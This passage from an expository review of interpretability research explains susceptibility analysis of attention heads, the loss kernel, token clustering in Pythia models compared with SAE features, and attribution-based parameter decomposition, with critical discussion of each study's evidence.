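In this table, the first component has the same loading on all four heads. It contributes 3 to every entry in the first two rows and −3 to every entry in the last two, and accounts for about 95% of the variance. The second component accounts for the remaining 5%. It adds 1 for heads A and B on the word ending and subtracts 1 for them on the repeated token, and does the reverse for C and D. The second component therefore pairs a group of heads (A and B) with a kind of data (repeated sequences as opposed to word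 endings).

Heads A and B still have positive susceptibilities for the repeated token. They express it only relative to the first component, which all the heads share.

Baker and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such pairings. They describe the data in terms of modes, patterns that link kinds of context to kinds of continuation, and show that the response matrix is a product,

$$X = C P.$$

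Here $C$ records how much of each mode a shift in the data contains, and $P$ records how strongly each head responds to each mode. Researchers can estimate $X$, but not $C$ or $P$. Many different pairs of matrices multiply to the same $X$, and PCA gives a pair whose components are at right angles, even though the modes' effects on the heads need not be. Baker and colleagues therefore expect PCA to return mixtures of modes, or coarser versions of them. The derivation also covers only shifts that change what follows a context, whereas a shift toward computer code also changes how common the contexts are.

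### Three components in the 3-million-parameter transformer

For the real matrix, Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, including code, patents, court opinions and company emails. They rescaled the columns to equal variance and ran PCA on each layer separately. To interpret a component, they looked at the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many followed simple patterns. A token counted as part of an induction pattern if it belonged to a pair of tokens that had occurred earlier in the text and whose second token follows the first at most about 5% of the time in general.

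| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Main contrast in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Word endings against induction patterns |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Closing brackets, with other patterns mixed in |

The first component loads nearly equally on every head. Baker and colleagues connect it to word segmentation, because a model whose input is fragments of words has to learn where words begin and end.

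The second component has positive loadings on heads 0:1, 0:4, 0:5, 1:6 and 1:7 and negative loadings on all the others. The five with positive loadings are the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads. Relative to the first component, these five express induction patterns, while the other heads suppress those patterns. The result also held in three more copies of the model, in which different heads have these functions.

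| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The third component is much less clear. Five heads have positive loadings, and earlier ablations had linked three of them (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) to closing brackets. Another, 1:4, seems to specialise in phrasal verbs and in patterns such as the slashes of a web address. Baker and colleagues suggest that one could view these as a generalised kind of bracket, but that explanation is flexible enough to fit many heads.

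### Why every head seems to respond alike

The first component may partly be a product of the definition. To find $\phi_C$, the sampling moves only the head. But a covariance also requires the average of $\ell_{xy}-L$, and Baker and colleagues take that average from a separate run in which every weight moves. Rearranging their estimator gives

$$\hat{\chi} = -\mathrm{Cov}_C\big(\phi_C,\ \ell_{xy}-L\big) + \overline{\phi}_C\,\Big(\overline{(\ell_{xy}-L)}_{\text{all}} - \overline{(\ell_{xy}-L)}_{C}\Big),$$

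where the subscript $C$ means that only the head moves and "all" means that the whole model does. The average over the whole model is the same number for every head. If moving all the weights changes the losses far more than moving one head, the second term will follow nearly the same pattern across tokens for every head, and rescaling the columns removes the differences in size. The result would be a large component with equal loadings on all the heads.

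On this reading, a high score on the first component would mean that disturbing the whole model worsens its prediction of a token more than its predictions of most others, rather than that every head suppresses the token. This seems plausible for word endings and repeated sequences, which a disturbed model can no longer work out, whereas it can still guess spaces because they are common.

It would also explain a puzzling result from *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study of the same model. The average susceptibility for induction patterns was slightly negative early in training, then rose in both layers as the induction circuit formed. Under the usual reading, this rise would mean that the heads came to suppress these patterns just as the model learned to predict them. Recomputing the matrix with both averages taken from samples that move only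 the head would show how much of the first component remains. The second component should be less affected because it depends on differences between heads.

### How much weight a small component can bear

A component with only 0.39% of the variance may still support a claim about a functional unit, because its share depends on how large the shared response is, and a small difference between heads can still be real. Without the first component, the second accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. An even split among the seven remaining components would give each 14%. The third component has 16% and 13%, so its size is no reason to single it out.

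The second component is unlikely to have separated the circuit's heads from the rest by chance. It had to have both positive and negative loadings, because it is orthogonal to the first component, which has nearly equal loadings on all the heads. But that doesn't determine which heads have which sign. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups. If every division were equally likely, the chance of separating the circuit's heads from the rest in both layers would be about one in 16,000, and the separation appeared in all four runs. The researchers could choose among a few components and a few known types of head, which makes a chance match more likely, but not nearly enough to explain the result.

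The second component was also stable when Baker and colleagues drew ten fresh samples of tokens. This is weaker evidence than the agreement across training runs, where each run needed its own sampling. All the tokens share the same few hundred sampled settings of each head, so an error in the SGLD sampling would affect every token, and adding more tokens can't average it out.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), by Gordon, Baker and colleagues, includes a control in which $n\beta$ was set to zero, so that the samples were Gaussian noise around the trained weights and did not depend on the loss. With this change, the responses of the 32 components studied became much more alike. Sampling according to the loss therefore helps tell components apart, and a simpler way of perturbing the weights would lose some of that information.

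The claim that PCA finds the whole induction circuit is harder to defend. Baker and colleagues analysed the two layers separately and matched the results by the kind of data involved, so no single component contained all five heads. When Wang, Baker and colleagues analysed all 16 heads together, the second component's loadings were mostly positive in layer 0 and mostly negative in layer 1, so sorting the heads by sign would mostly have separated the two layers. The circuit's heads still stood out within their own layers, with the largest loadings in layer 0 and the least negative in layer 1.

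A further analysis used susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. Its second component separated the six multigram heads in layer 1 from that layer's induction heads. Its third component put the two induction heads on the same side as 0:2 and 0:7, and on the opposite side from the current-token head. This analysis therefore supports the division within layer 1 more strongly than it supports the five-head group.

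Researchers also knew the circuit beforehand. Without that knowledge, they would have seen two heads in layer 1 that differ from the other six on repeated sequences, which is a good lead but not yet a circuit. The LLC curves gave much the same lead, but susceptibilities also show which kind of data is relevant, and they need only one checkpoint.

The textbook induction circuit has no current-token head, but Wang, Baker and colleagues define the circuit to include it, so the exact match is partly a result of their definition. However, the head joins the group in every run, so it may have a part in induction that the textbook account leaves out. Path patching from that head to the induction heads could test this. Baker and colleagues didn't intervene on the groups that PCA returned, so the causal evidence that these heads work together comes from earlier studies. In *Patterning* (2026), though,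 Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to choose which tokens to reweight to alter how the circuit forms.

### The spacing fin

PCA can only find straight directions in the table of responses, so Wang, Baker and colleagues used UMAP to look for other shapes and see how they develop. UMAP draws points from a space with many dimensions in two or three, while trying to keep close neighbours together. Each point is one of 260,000 tokens in its context, and its position depends on its 16 susceptibilities. They plotted the points at four checkpoints, from step 900 to the end of training, and coloured them by kind of token.

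The UMAP picture is long and thin because the first component dominates. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the induction circuit develops, the picture thickens and the induction patterns separate from the word endings. The change is also visible without UMAP, because the second component's share of the variance among induction patterns rises from 2.3% to 6.4%.

Wang, Baker and colleagues' new finding is that many space, newline and tab tokens move out of the main body during training and end up in a protrusion they call the spacing fin. The fin consists of spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens, as in indented computer code. Tokens further out along the fin tend to follow longer runs of spaces, which reach hundreds of tokens at the edge. The researchers suggest that the model has developed some structure for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them.

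UMAP does not preserve distances between far-apart regions, draws sparse and dense regions as if they were equally dense, and can produce false clusters when it considers too few neighbours. To guard against these distortions, Wang, Baker and colleagues varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that didn't appear in every picture. The fin appeared in every picture and in all four training runs, although the spacing tokens broke away from the main body and later rejoined it in only two of those runs. The fin isn't visible in a plot of the first three principal components, so these tokens are separated along later components, each of which accounts for at most 0.33% of the variance.

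The best evidence that the fin is more than a product of UMAP comes from the susceptibilities. Wang, Baker and colleagues averaged each head's susceptibilities over spacing tokens preceded by at least a given number of spacing tokens. The averages changed as that number increased from 1 to 80, so the heads' responses depend on the length of the run.

That does not show that the model counts. Long runs can only occur well into a text, and Baker and colleagues had found that susceptibilities tend to rise with context length, especially for the multigram heads in layer 1. Comparing runs of different lengths at the same position would remove this effect. A head that spreads its attention over all preceding spaces would also respond differently to 5 spaces than to 50, even if no later part of the model used the number.

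An intervention could separate these possibilities. In a line of code that needs eight spaces of indentation, a researcher could replace the activations after the eighth space with those recorded after the fourth. If the model counts, it should predict more spaces instead of starting the line. Wang, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully explain how the structure works, and they note that it is not obviously produced by a small set of heads. The fin is therefore a group of inputs that the model seems to treat alike, and no group of components is known to produce it. The paper also does not compare the fin with SAE features, which might well include one for long runs of spaces. The tokenizer probably also makes the fin more prominent, since it often turns single spaces into separate tokens.

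### Larger models and what sampling costs

Each component needs its own SGLD run, which makes susceptibilities expensive. For the final checkpoints of the four small models, Baker and colleagues used 16 A100 graphics processors for about 50 hours each, or roughly 200 processor-hours per model. They estimate the time for one checkpoint as proportional to

$$m\,C\,(T + kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ the number of SGLD samples (around 100), $T$ the time for one training step, $k$ the number of datasets and $F$ the time for one forward pass. Studying a model at many points in training typically costs about as much as training it did.

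They also ran the method on all 384 heads in each of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, at about $2,000 and $5,000 per checkpoint, but they report only the cost, not the responses. They don't expect PCA to be enough for larger models, and they leave open whether more complex analysis will find more complex structure there. The doubts about SGLD in LLC estimates apply here too.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) had a different purpose in *Patterning in Practice*, the largest application so far. They studied a reward model with 9 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2. Developers train reward models to score a chatbot's answers, using pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. These models often favour long or heavily formatted answers. The researchers measured this tendency with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style on Easy questions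 and the plainer style on Hard ones.

They replaced $\phi_C$ for each head with the model's loss on the Easy, Normal and Hard questions, which gave a response matrix with three rows and 74,508 columns, one for each training pair. They then used the matrix in reverse, specifying a change in loss, mainly higher on Easy and lower on Hard, and calculating the smallest reweighting of the training pairs that should produce it. Retraining on the reweighted data raised accuracy on Hard questions from 42.4% to 56.6% and lowered it on Easy questions from 87.6% to 73.6%. The new model therefore relied less on style, but it was not a better judge overall because average accuracy barely changed.

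The weights also helped explain a side effect. Accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on the Easy versions of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long answer to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs an average weight of only 0.27, and about a quarter of the weights were negative, which the researchers implemented by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. To test whether the weights caused the fall, they reset all 2,112 to 1 and retrained. As predicted, the fall shrank, to 13 points.

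The theory behind susceptibilities covers only very small shifts, and the shifts here were large. Wang, Donoway and Murfet say that the theory gives only a direction for the change, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding. They also used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure much of the success. On a second benchmark, which they had consulted when choosing their settings, accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

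The study provides no evidence that susceptibilities capture anything SAE features miss. SteerRM, a method that suppresses SAE features for formatting, gained up to 10.3 points on Hard questions in its main version and 13.2 when its developers used examples from RM-Bench to choose the features. Those gains were on other reward models, so they are only roughly comparable with the study's 14.2-point gain. SteerRM also needs no retraining, while estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors. Some of that computation can be reused across models, because the same weights improved Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one. In a Llama model of similar size to the original, the gain was only 2.8 points.

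None of this identifies groups of heads in the 9-billion-parameter model. The three rows of its response matrix describe behaviour, and the same samples of the whole model's weights can be used to compute any number of such rows. To look for functional groups of heads, a researcher would have to repeat the sampling for each of several hundred heads.

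## Grouping inputs by how their losses move together

Principal component analysis of the response matrix grouped its columns, which are attention heads. Researchers can also group its rows, which are tokens in their contexts. If disturbing the weights tends to make two predictions better or worse together, the network probably computes both with some of the same machinery. A group of such inputs suggests that a functional unit exists, but researchers still have to find which parts of the network belong to it.

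### Clustering tokens by their gradients

The least compute-intensive way to compare two predictions is to compare their gradients. The gradient of a token's loss gives how fast that loss rises as each weight increases. Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients for three tokens are (3, 1), (6, 2) and (−1, 3). The first two point in the same direction, so any small change in the weights moves the second token's loss twice as far as the first's. The third is at right angles to both. If the two weights change randomly and independently by similar amounts, changes in the third token's loss are uncorrelated with changes in the other two.

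Michaud, Liu and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023). They hypothesise that a network learns many separate abilities, called quanta, and uses some of them far more often than others. They clustered tokens by the angle between their gradients, hoping that each cluster would correspond to one quantum.

The cluster sizes are weak evidence that the clusters are quanta. Loss falls with model size as a power law with exponent 0.083, so the theory implies that the $k$-th most common quantum has a frequency proportional to $k^{-1.083}$, which makes the tenth about a twelfth as common as the first. The cluster sizes did shrink at very roughly this rate, but Michaud and colleagues put the uncertainty in the measured exponent at 0.2 or more, over twice the 0.083 they were trying to detect. A toy model of noisy clustering also produced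 similar curves.

Most of the clusters involved predicting a single token. One exception was predicting newlines in text with a limited line length, which a model can do well only by tracking the line's length. Marks and colleagues later used the same clustering in their automatic pipeline to choose the behaviours for which they built circuits from SAE features.

### From gradients to the loss kernel

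A gradient describes only the first small step away from the trained weights. Suppose one token's loss is $u^2$ and another's is $3u^2$, where $u$ is a weight with a trained value of zero. Both gradients are zero, so the angle between them is undefined, but the two losses rise together as $u$ moves away from zero.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, handle such cases by sampling. They use SGLD to draw settings of all the weights near the trained ones, record the loss on every input at each setting, and compute the covariance for every pair of inputs $z$ and $z'$:

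$$K(z, z') = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big[\ell(z; w),\ \ell(z'; w)\big].$$

They usually rescale this to a correlation, which is 1 for the two losses above.

Susceptibilities are closely related to the loss kernel. If the sampling varies only one head's weights, averaging $K(z, z')$ over all $z'$ gives the covariance between the loss on $z$ and the overall loss. Reversing its sign and subtracting the average over tokens gives, in principle, that head's susceptibility for $z$. The loss kernel shows which pairs of inputs go together, but it doesn't identify the components that connect them. Each susceptibility is tied to one component, but averaging over $z'$ removes the information about individual pairs.

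Adam and colleagues prove that if a network performs two tasks with two separate sets of weights, the losses on an input from one task and an input from the other have zero covariance. This is because the total loss is a sum of one term per set, so the two sets vary independently when the weights are sampled. But zero covariance doesn't establish that two tasks use separate weights. If one loss changes in proportion to a weight $u$ and another in proportion to $u^2$, and $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, the covariance is zero although both losses depend on the same weight. Adam and colleagues also note that real networks may not keep their mechanisms in separate weights.

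They tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that does addition and division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. Over 10,000 inputs, the kernel separated the two tasks into two clusters. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, while those between inputs from the same task were much larger. The method also found a small third cluster containing the divisions of zero, where the answer is always zero, although nothing labeled these as a special case.

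One weakness of the test is that each task had its own tokens, so the weights that encode them were separate by design. Those weights could help form two clusters even if the tasks shared much of the middle of the network. This wouldn't easily explain why the covariances between tasks are so close to zero, but sampling only the middle of the network would be a cleaner test. Adam and colleagues say they don't understand the model well enough to know whether its two mechanisms are really separate.

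### Photographs and the WordNet hierarchy

In a larger test, they computed the kernel for Inception-v1 on 10,000 photographs. Inception-v1 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts pictures into 1,000 classes taken from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy (a terrier is a kind of dog, and a dog is a kind of animal).

In a UMAP plot of the kernel, animals were separate from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between. Dogs, primates, birds and insects each had their own region among the animals. To measure agreement with WordNet, the researchers took each image's 30 nearest neighbours and divided the share that belonged to the image's category by that category's share of all images. They called this ratio the lift. For example, if 60% of a terrier's neighbours were dogs and 12% of all images showed dogs, the lift would be 5. The measured lift was above 1, and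 it was highest for categories of intermediate breadth.

Two images with the same label can have correlated losses simply because noise in the network's final layer raises or lowers the score of that label for both. This effect is strong enough that Adam and colleagues could recover the labels perfectly from an untrained network after ten steps of SGLD. They therefore removed links between images with the same label before drawing the map. The map of an untrained network then showed almost no structure. During training, animals separated from objects by step 710, dogs formed a cluster by step 1,388, and finer groups followed.

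The result also depends on the strength of the localisation term, $\gamma$. An image's neighbours tended to share its colours when $\gamma$ was low and its place in WordNet when $\gamma$ was high. The kernel changed little between $\gamma = 900$ and $\gamma = 1500$, which is a reason independent of WordNet to trust the stronger settings. Someone studying a network without a known hierarchy would need such a reason, since the maps from weak and strong settings would both look orderly.

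Agreement with WordNet is also a fairly easy test for a measure of similarity between photographs, because related kinds of animals tend to look alike. Similarity between the network's activations might match WordNet just as well. Adam and colleagues leave open how the loss kernel relates to activation similarity, so the result doesn't show that the kernel captures anything that activation similarity doesn't.

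In a further experiment, the researchers gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and trained the classifier until it converged. The mislabelled images formed their own cluster, which reflects the network's need to memorise them rather than what they show. Their losses also varied about twice as much under sampling as those of other images. In a random pair with one image of each kind, the mislabelled image had the higher variance about 96% of the time. But the kernel doesn't show which weights do the memorising, and Adam and colleagues describe it as a tool for generating hypotheses because it measures correlation, not causation.

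### Modes, and what follows a full stop

*Towards Spectroscopy*, by Gordon, Baker and colleagues, applies the approach to language by clustering tokens according to their susceptibilities. Its theory uses modes, which are patterns that link kinds of context to kinds of continuation.

In the example that the researchers use, three contexts are equally common and all end in a full stop. A capitalised word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third with probability 1/2. Put the contexts in columns, with the probability of a capital in the top row and of a newline in the bottom row. Singular value decomposition splits this table into two modes:

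$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first mode describes what can follow a full stop in general. The second describes the contrast between capitals and newlines, and the ambiguous third context does not contribute to it. If capitals are more likely than newlines in that context, the first mode shifts toward capitals, but the context still does not contribute to the second.

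A token's susceptibilities are then a weighted sum over pairs of modes:

$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta} s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta} - \bar\chi.$$

The weight $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ is the context's weight in mode $\alpha$ times the continuation's weight in mode $\beta$, and it depends only on the data. The response $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ depends on the model, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant that makes the average zero. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. Gordon and colleagues therefore interpret a cluster as a set of tokens that share a strong mode to which the model has learned to respond.

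The paper's example shows that sharing a mode does not fully explain the clusters. It compares a capital after the first context with a newline after the second. In the second mode, the capital and its context both have positive weights, while the newline and its context both have negative weights. The products are equal, so the two cases have the same $s_{22}$. They also have the same $s_{11}$, and differ only in the mixed terms, $s_{12}$ and $s_{21}$. Capitals and newlines fall into different clusters, which would not happen if the model responded only to matched pairs of modes, so the mixed terms must matter.

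The full sum is still correct, but nobody can compute the modes of real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every continuation in every context. The link between a particular cluster and a particular mode is therefore a hypothesis. Tokens that follow their contexts for different reasons could also end up close together by coincidence, since the method describes each token with only a few dozen numbers.

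### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in all, and measured each token's susceptibility for 32 components.

1. Rescale each component's susceptibilities to equal variance, then subtract each token's average over the components. This removes the response that all components share, which otherwise accounts for 71% of the variance.
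2. Link each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours stronger links.
3. Pick a random token and take a random walk along the links, returning to the start with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Rank the other tokens by how often the walk visits them.
4. Going down the ranking, find the cut-off that gives the group with the lowest conductance, a measure of how much of a group's linkage leads outside it.
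5. Reject the group if it has fewer than 20 tokens, or if it includes more than 99% of the tokens the walk reached. Otherwise keep it as a cluster.
6. Set aside the tokens just examined and repeat from step 3 until fewer than 0.1% are left.

The conductance of a group $S$ is the total strength of the links that leave it, divided by the sum of its members' link strengths. (If that sum is more than half of the total for all tokens, the divisor is instead the sum for the tokens outside $S$.) For example, if three tokens have links of strength 1 to one another and one link of strength 1 leads outside, the sum is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and the conductance is 1/7. A group with no internal links has a conductance of 1.

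This procedure gave 510 clusters. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a label for each. The researchers reviewed the labels and checked 30 tokens from each of twelve clusters. In seven of these clusters, more than 90% of the tokens fitted the theme. Only one cluster had fewer than 75% that fitted.

Many clusters separate different uses of the same token. An asterisk for multiplication and one for italics are in different clusters, as are opening and closing quotation marks. Other clusters group different tokens together, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject, or "thus", "therefore" and "hence". These groups are more abstract than a single word, but they are still small patterns of grammar, and Gordon and colleagues describe even their most abstract clusters as quite low-level. The average cluster has only as much variety as two to four equally common tokens would.

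The clustering itself may favour such patterns. The clusters average 976 tokens each, so together they contain at most about 498,000 of the 780,000 tokens. Much of the rest is in the dense main body that step 5 rejects. A prediction that depends on several patterns at once would probably fall there, so the method is best at finding tokens that follow for one clear reason and may leave out predictions that draw on topic or meaning.

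The control that replaced loss-guided sampling with plain Gaussian noise still found many groups of similar tokens. Its 288 clusters were smaller and less varied, and they did not separate opening from closing quotation marks.

### The comparison with SAE features

Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with SAE features from Pythia-70M, because no trained SAEs were available for Pythia-14M. They used three SAEs from layers 2 to 4, each with 32,768 features. They chose up to 30 tokens from each cluster and took a window of about 60 tokens around each one. A feature counted as active on a chosen token if its strength there was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth for that window. A feature matched a cluster if it was active on at least 80% of the tokens chosen from that cluster.

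By this rule, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) have a match. The researchers also tested the matching features on tokens from 20 other clusters, and almost all of the features were active on less than 5% of those tokens. This agreement is hard to produce by chance, so two very different methods find many of the same patterns. Gordon and colleagues warn against treating the 50.8% figure as evidence of anything more than consistency.

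Some of the matches are doubtful. Their full list shows one feature from layer 3, number 1074, as the match for five clusters:

- "D" in a code function called DSP16
- "Let" at the start of a mathematics problem
- the variable name "v" after "Let"
- "usepackage" in LaTeX documents
- part of an address in the emails of the company Enron

No single one of these patterns explains when this feature is active. Checking 20 random clusters would usually miss this, because the other four clusters are only a small fraction of the 510. In other cases, the clusters are finer than the features. Four clusters for the word "and" share one feature, as do four clusters for the word "I".

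The more abstract clusters match SAE features less often. Only 3 of the 18 clusters that the researchers list as examples of higher-level patterns have a match. But the matching rule puts such clusters at a disadvantage, so the unmatched half isn't necessarily structure that SAEs miss. Suppose 40% of a cluster's tokens are "will", 30% are "should" and 30% are "would", and the SAE has a perfect feature for each word. The best single feature is active on only 40% of the tokens, so the cluster has no match even though the three features together cover all of it. At most, the SAE would have failed to show that the three words belong together.

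There are other reasons why a match could be missing:

- The two models differ, and Pythia-70M may represent a pattern in a layer outside the three, or not at all.
- The 80% threshold is hard to apply to 30 examples. If a feature is active on exactly 80% of a cluster, the measured share will typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Two clusters have the same label, for the double space between multiple-choice options, yet one has a match and the other doesn't.
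- Each token belongs to at most one cluster. A token that fits two patterns goes to one of them, while the SAE may have its strongest feature for the other.
- The comparison reads the features at the chosen token itself, when the model has already seen it. Susceptibilities concern the prediction of that token, which the model makes one position earlier. A feature meaning "a modal verb is likely next" would be the natural partner of the modal-verb cluster, but it would be active one position too early to count.

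Nobody has measured how much of the unmatched half each reason explains. A fairer comparison would be to train several SAEs on Pythia-14M, read their features at both positions, and test whether any small set of features can predict which held-out tokens belong to a cluster. Clusters that no small set could predict would be good candidates for structure that SAEs lack, but none of the 251 unmatched clusters has been shown to meet this standard yet.

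Conversely, at most 259 of the roughly 98,000 features in the three dictionaries have a matching cluster. This is partly due to the amount of data. A pattern needs at least 20 similar examples among the 780,000 tokens to form a cluster, while researchers often train SAEs on billions of tokens. Still, on present evidence, features give a far more detailed catalogue than clusters do.

### Linked clusters

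The best candidates for larger structure are sequences of clusters. In HTML, the markup language of web pages, a link begins with a tag such as `<a href="...">` and ends with `</a>`. Pythia-14M has clusters for nearly every step:

1. the opening angle bracket
2. the tag's name, such as "a" or "div"
3. a keyword such as "href" or "class"
4. the equals sign and quotation mark that follow it
5. the bracket that ends the opening tag
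6. the start of the closing tag
7. the name repeated in the closing tag
8. the final bracket

Gordon and colleagues link one cluster to another if the contexts of the second often contain a token from the first. They describe similar networks for blocks of computer code, LaTeX formulas, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems. The network for mathematics problems starts with "Let" or "Suppose", moves on to naming variables, then to "Calculate" or "What is", and ends with an answer such as "True".

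If one mechanism in the model handled the whole sequence, it would be a higher-level functional unit in a strong sense. It would span many features, and knowing about it would let us predict that the model closes the tag it opened. However, the links come from the order of these steps in web pages, not from the model. A model that learned each step separately, with unrelated components, could produce the same network of clusters.

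If the steps share a mechanism, the existing measurements should show some components responding unusually strongly in all the linked clusters but not in other clusters of code. The researchers don't report this comparison. A stronger test would be to take a page that opens with one tag, replace the activations at the tag's name with those from a page that opens with a different tag, and check whether the model then writes the closing tag for the second page's tag. Ablating the heads that carry this information should then disrupt closing tags more than opening ones.

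The network isn't evidence that SAEs miss this structure either. Gordon and colleagues point out that Bricken and colleagues described a very similar network of SAE features for HTML in 2023, in a one-layer transformer.

### The clusters in larger Pythia models

To test whether the clusters were specific to Pythia-14M, Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities for the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They used each model's susceptibilities to rebuild the links between tokens, then recalculated the conductance of the original 510 clusters. The clusters' conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M therefore tend to have similar susceptibilities in models up to a hundred times larger.

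Random sets are a weak comparison, though. Many clusters consist of one token from one kind of document, and almost any model that has learned common words might respond to such tokens in similar ways. Sets drawn from outside the cluster, but with the same mix of tokens and documents, would show how much the finer distinctions persist. The researchers conclude that the clusters reflect structure in the data that larger models also learn to respond to. This leaves open whether the models handle those patterns with similar components.

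Clustering the larger models directly gave fewer clusters.

| Size of Pythia model | 14M | 31M | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 510 | 358 | 254 | 311 | 241 | 249 |
| Components measured | 32 | 56 | 56 | 158 | 410 | 410 |

Nearly all of these clusters were easy to interpret, but most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. A method for finding higher-level structure should ideally find more of it in more capable models, so this trend is disappointing. Gordon and colleagues suggest three possible causes. SGLD may sample a larger model's weights less well, distances between points become noisier as the number of components grows, and a larger model may respond to so many modes that its clusters become hard to tell apart.

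The first two would be problems with the measurement, while the third would be a real property of the models. Taking more samples could begin to separate them, since every model was given the same 400 draws per component. If the number of clusters rose, poor sampling would be at least part of the cause. One could also repeat the clustering on random subsets of 32 components, which would reduce the noise from extra dimensions. More sampling would require a lot of compute for the largest models, where a run took up to five days on 40 H200 processors, but the subset test could reuse the existing measurements.

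If larger models respond to many modes at once, assigning each token to a single cluster is the wrong approach. Gordon and colleagues suggest that dictionary learning on the susceptibilities may be necessary, which would describe each token as a sum of several patterns. SAEs do this with activations, so the patterns could depend on the dictionary's size and random seed, as SAE features do.

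## Splitting the weights themselves into working parts

Clustering tokens does not show which weights process them. Parameter decomposition instead starts by splitting a trained network's weights into parts, each meant to do one job, and then examines which inputs require each part.

One reason to split weights instead of activations is that a mechanism may be spread over several layers. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over many layers. One direction in the space of all the weights could contain this whole mechanism, which no single layer's activations do. A mechanism also need not correspond to one activation direction. If a layer doubles every activation in a ten-dimensional space, the weights perform only one operation, but a transcoder can describe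 it with more and more specialised features as its dictionary grows.

### Three requirements and a toy model

Braun and colleagues call their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It treats the network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta^*$, and looks for parts $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ that are lists of the same length, so a part can include weights from any layer. The parts have to meet three requirements:

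- Faithfulness: the parts add up to the original weights. (This is different from the faithfulness of a circuit, which concerns behaviour.)
- Minimality: on any one input, a few parts are enough to reproduce the network's output.
- Simplicity: each part has low rank and involves few layers. A matrix of rank one reads along a single direction and writes along a single direction.

The toy model that squeezes five features into two dimensions shows why all three are necessary. It computes $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. For the five evenly spaced directions in the earlier example,

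$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.31 & -0.81 & -0.81 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0.95 & 0.59 & -0.59 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix},$$

and $b$ subtracts 0.31 from each output. When only feature 1 is active, setting the last four columns of $W$ to zero leaves the output unchanged, so the model needs only the first column for this input.

| How to split $W$ | Number of parts | Rank of each part | Parts needed for feature 2 alone |
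|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it whole | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| By rows | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| By columns | 5 | 1 | 1 |

All three splits are faithful, but the whole matrix isn't as simple as it could be, and the rows aren't minimal. For example, when given feature 2, the model with only the second row outputs 0.59 for feature 2 and 0.25 for feature 3, which is inactive. Only the columns do well on all three requirements. Singular value decomposition could not have found them, because it returns at most two parts for a matrix of rank two.

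APD looks for such a split by training the parts:

1. Penalise any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights.
2. Run the original network on a batch of inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to each output.
3. Add up only the parts with the largest contributions, run the network with those weights, and penalise any difference from the original output.
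4. Penalise the active parts for having many large singular values, which pushes them toward low rank and few layers.

In the five-feature model, the parts APD learned pointed in almost exactly the same directions as the columns of $W$ (average cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short. With forty features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996 and the parts were about 6% too short. Each part handles a single input feature, so these parts are no larger than features.

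Two more toy models tested APD on computation. The first used 50 neurons to approximate 100 functions, one for each input, and APD found a part for each function. The second spread the 50 neurons over two layers. Some parts in both models also partly computed a second function, more often in the two-layer model. Still, the two-layer result is promising because each part groups weights from both layers that serve the same function.

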